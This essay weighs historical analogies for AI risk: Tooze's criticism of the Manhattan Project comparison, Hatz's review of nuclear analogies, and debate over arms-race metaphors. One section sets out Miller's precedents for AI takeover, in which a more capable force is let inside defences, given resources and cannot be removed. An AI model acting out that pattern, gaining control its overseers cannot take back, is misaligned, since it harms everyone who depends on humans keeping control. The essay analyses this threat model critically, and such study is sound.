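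In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues that people should be more suspicious of historical comparisons in general. When the present is uncertain, he says, people reach for fascism, the nuclear arms race or a second Cold War. They know that these stories ended fairly well, since fascism lost, governments managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. The comparison therefore reassures people even if nobody mentions the ending. Tooze notes that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima.

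He accepts that a consoling story can rally people to a fight they might win, but he worries that it leads them to underestimate the danger and, above all, how new the situation is. He had made a similar complaint a few months earlier in *What times are these*, after a panel in Berlin where he felt like a mad uncle crying fire while sensible people answered talk of crisis by invoking old promises.

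Tooze's main example of what is new is who runs and funds the AI race. His Financial Times column appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). The Trump administration had linked its Genesis Mission, a government AI programme, to the Manhattan Project. But the government paid for the Manhattan Project, whereas the leading figures in AI are business people with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules to protect their own position.

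Tooze also repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The project cost about $2 billion, and even in its most expensive year it took less than half a percent of American output. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* puts this year's spending by America's biggest technology companies at $900 billion, much of it for AI, and says they have borrowed more than $400 billion this year to help pay for it. A government that agreed with China to slow down would risk a financial crisis at home, so it might reject a deal that would otherwise suit both countries.

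The sums spent on AI are less unusual than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Fortune (2026) compares them with investment in American railways before the crash of 1873. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres will average 3.63% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. The railways took 2.24% a year from 1870 to 1890, so the share spent on data centres would be larger, but less than twice as large. Private interests also had a stake in the nuclear arms race. Tooze himself cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, and says contractors worked to keep Washington alarmed so that the spending would continue.

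Tooze's claim that analogies console fits the Manhattan Project and the Cold War much better than it fits other cases. People who compare AI with 1914 or the conquest of Mexico are choosing events that ended terribly. Tooze also makes comparisons himself. He describes the AI race as a mix of *Dr. Strangelove* and Gordon Gekko, the financier in *Wall Street*. On the Sinica Podcast, he rejected comparisons of China with imperial or Nazi Germany but defended comparative history. He seems to object mainly to treating the present as a repeat of one familiar episode.

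In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) admits that it is odd to look to history for guidance on a technology that has never existed before. He still thinks it worthwhile, because many radical technologies have arrived over the past two centuries, and he recommends studying several episodes rather than a single favourite. That works for economic growth, where each new technology adds a case, but wars over a new technology are much rarer, so forecasters have fewer episodes to compare.

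### When a mechanism carries over

A stronger reply to Tooze is that the same mechanism can operate in different circumstances. Armies no longer depend on railway timetables, but a government could still fear that it will lose the war if it waits a day.

This defence works only if a forecaster can show that the mechanism's conditions would hold in a conflict over AI. Evidence about 1914 cannot show that striking first would bring a large advantage today, because that depends on facts about AI, such as whether a cyberattack could disable a rival's weapons and how quickly the rival could recover.

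Many new facts only change the quantities in a known mechanism. In the earlier example of preventive war, B had no reason to attack once each side expected to lose 100 from fighting. If a strike on American data centres started a financial crisis that also ruined the attacker's banks, the attacker's losses would rise towards that level. If the crisis hurt only the United States, the strike would be more tempting. The theory covers both cases, although the Manhattan Project offers no precedent for such a crisis.

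Processes that did not occur in past wars are a bigger problem. Rendall and colleagues found no precedent in earlier arms races for humans losing control of what they were racing to build. A forecaster who considers only the mechanisms seen in past wars would miss this possibility, however well they understood those mechanisms. Tooze's warning applies most strongly here, because someone who finds a situation familiar has little reason to look for what they have missed.

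### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Some uses of history do not require the past to resemble the future closely. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She excluded those that did not engage seriously with a nuclear case and those that made no recommendations.

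The works cover the early development of the technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Many acknowledge large differences between AI and nuclear weapons, such as the role of private companies and the difficulty of detecting software. Critics often conclude that the nuclear analogy is useless. Hatz disagrees because she finds that researchers use it in three ways that do not depend on close similarity.

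One approach is to borrow concepts. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues (2022) started from the theory of nuclear arms races, changed the parts that did not fit, and combined it with the theory of patent races. Their model suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that investing in safety can sometimes increase risk because competitors respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

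Researchers also use nuclear history as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Other researchers examined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and found reasons why a similar agency for AI would struggle. Hatz considers this finding useful because it helps to know which policies won't transfer.

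The third use is to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. In the 1940s the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, which the Baruch Plan later proposed. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revived the idea for AI. That history makes such a plan harder to dismiss as unthinkable, though it cannot show that the plan would work.

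Hatz is right that concepts borrowed from past cases can be useful even when those cases have little resemblance to AI, but warnings drawn from them require a closer resemblance than she allows. Ord's lesson, for example, holds only if AI secrets are about as hard to keep as atomic secrets were. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each could destroy the other. If so, governments might not limit AI until they feel similarly vulnerable, but that conclusion also depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons.

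Hatz's rules for choosing works may also favour the analogy, because someone who found nuclear history unhelpful would probably not have written an article with recommendations drawn from it. The review also does not measure whether policies based on the analogy work better than others. Hatz reports the limits that the researchers themselves admit, including that there has been only one nuclear age and that nobody can rerun it. She also notes that the comparisons have moved from the 1940s towards later treaties and regulators as AI has advanced, and suggests that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

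### Whether weak analogies add up

James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) draws on many precedents instead of examining one closely. It lists thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases in which something similar caused harm. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from AI.

The examples include Cortés and Pizarro, along with many less familiar cases. In 1644 a general of China's Ming dynasty let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help defeat rebels who had taken Beijing, and the Manchus went on to rule China. Miller thinks people might likewise turn to a powerful AI in an emergency and be unable to remove it afterwards. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within five days because staff and investors rebelled. Regulators have the legal power to close a giant bank but rarely dare to use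 it. The bank example is similar to Tooze's point about AI and the stock market, so the problem Tooze raises also has a partial precedent.

Miller concludes that the losing side usually makes the mistake of letting a more capable and better coordinated force inside its defences, giving it control of important resources, and trusting rules or shared interests to restrain it.

Many weak analogies can be persuasive together if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that AI will take over, and each precedent is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it is not. Ten independent precedents would raise the probability to about 25%. But if all ten illustrate the same point and come from the same kind of search, they may be worth no more than one, which would raise it only to about 6%. And if a determined writer could have found ten such cases whether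 or not AI was dangerous, they should not change the probability.

Miller's examples are more varied than Kokotajlo's. They include cancer cells, invasive species and religious orders, so the pattern can't be limited to Spanish conquistadors. But he was looking for cases of harm, and history contains enough of them to support almost any theory. Most introduced species never become pests. An old rule of thumb among ecologists is that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself and one in ten of those becomes a pest, though later studies found much higher rates for mammals and birds. In a comment on his essay, Miller agreed that it would have been stronger with examples of successful defence.

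Another problem is that, in several of Miller's cases, the main evidence that the winners were more capable is that they won. To use the pattern, forecasters would need a way to tell who is more capable before the contest. Even so, the catalogue is good evidence against the claim that a small or initially weak force could never take over.

### Whether comparisons make conflict more likely

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues that the words people use for AI can determine which policies they consider. A government that calls AI a "critical strategic asset" will probably think of export controls and secrecy, while one that calls it a "generally enabling technology" may think first of helping businesses adopt it. His review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, traces how metaphors influence a technology from its invention through research and policymaking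 to the courts. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) reports that he sorted 55 analogies into five groups by the aspect of AI they emphasise. According to The Regulatory Review, he doesn't think any one term is simply right or wrong.

Experiments on whether metaphors change people's minds have had mixed results. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) described crime in a city as either a beast or a virus. People who read the beast version were more likely to recommend tougher policing, and few noticed the metaphor's influence. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran similar experiments and found no such effect.

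Critics worry most about talk of an arms race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that an AI race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, even if the race exists only as a story. If American officials say they are in a race, Chinese officials could expect the Americans to hurry and speed up China's own work in response. The Americans might then see this as confirmation that they were right.

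Politicians use the comparison to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This is good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence of its effect, because Cruz might have opposed regulation anyway and found another argument.

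Surveys do not show whether the phrase "arms race" makes governments more likely to fight. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey that asked how likely an AI arms race between the United States and China is to lead to direct military conflict within a decade or two. The question measures what people expect. To test whether the phrase changes those expectations, researchers would need to ask some people about an "arms race" and others about "competition", then compare the answers. Even a difference in the answers would fall far short of showing that the phrase affects what governments do.

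The "missile gap" is an example of a false belief feeding a real arms race. In his 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy said the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built more long-range missiles than the United States had. The race also had other causes, because the US Air Force wanted the missiles and the Cuban Missile Crisis had humiliated Soviet leaders.

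The evidence on holy-war language is thinner. Nathan Kalmoe (2014) found that mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting for our future", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had called himself a "Butlerian Jihadist", but he also feared human extinction, and he may have chosen the name because he was already angry. If such language is dangerous, it probably has the most effect on a few people already inclined to violence, and is more likely to lead to isolated attacks than to war.

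A comparison with a past war can also make people more careful, as Kennedy's reading about 1914 seems to have done during the Cuban missile crisis. The book he read described leaders blundering into a war that would ruin them all. Cruz instead presents the AI race as a contest against an opponent, without a disaster that both sides need to avoid. A writer who wants to warn about war can choose a comparison that emphasizes shared disaster, but has little control over which comparisons politicians repeat.
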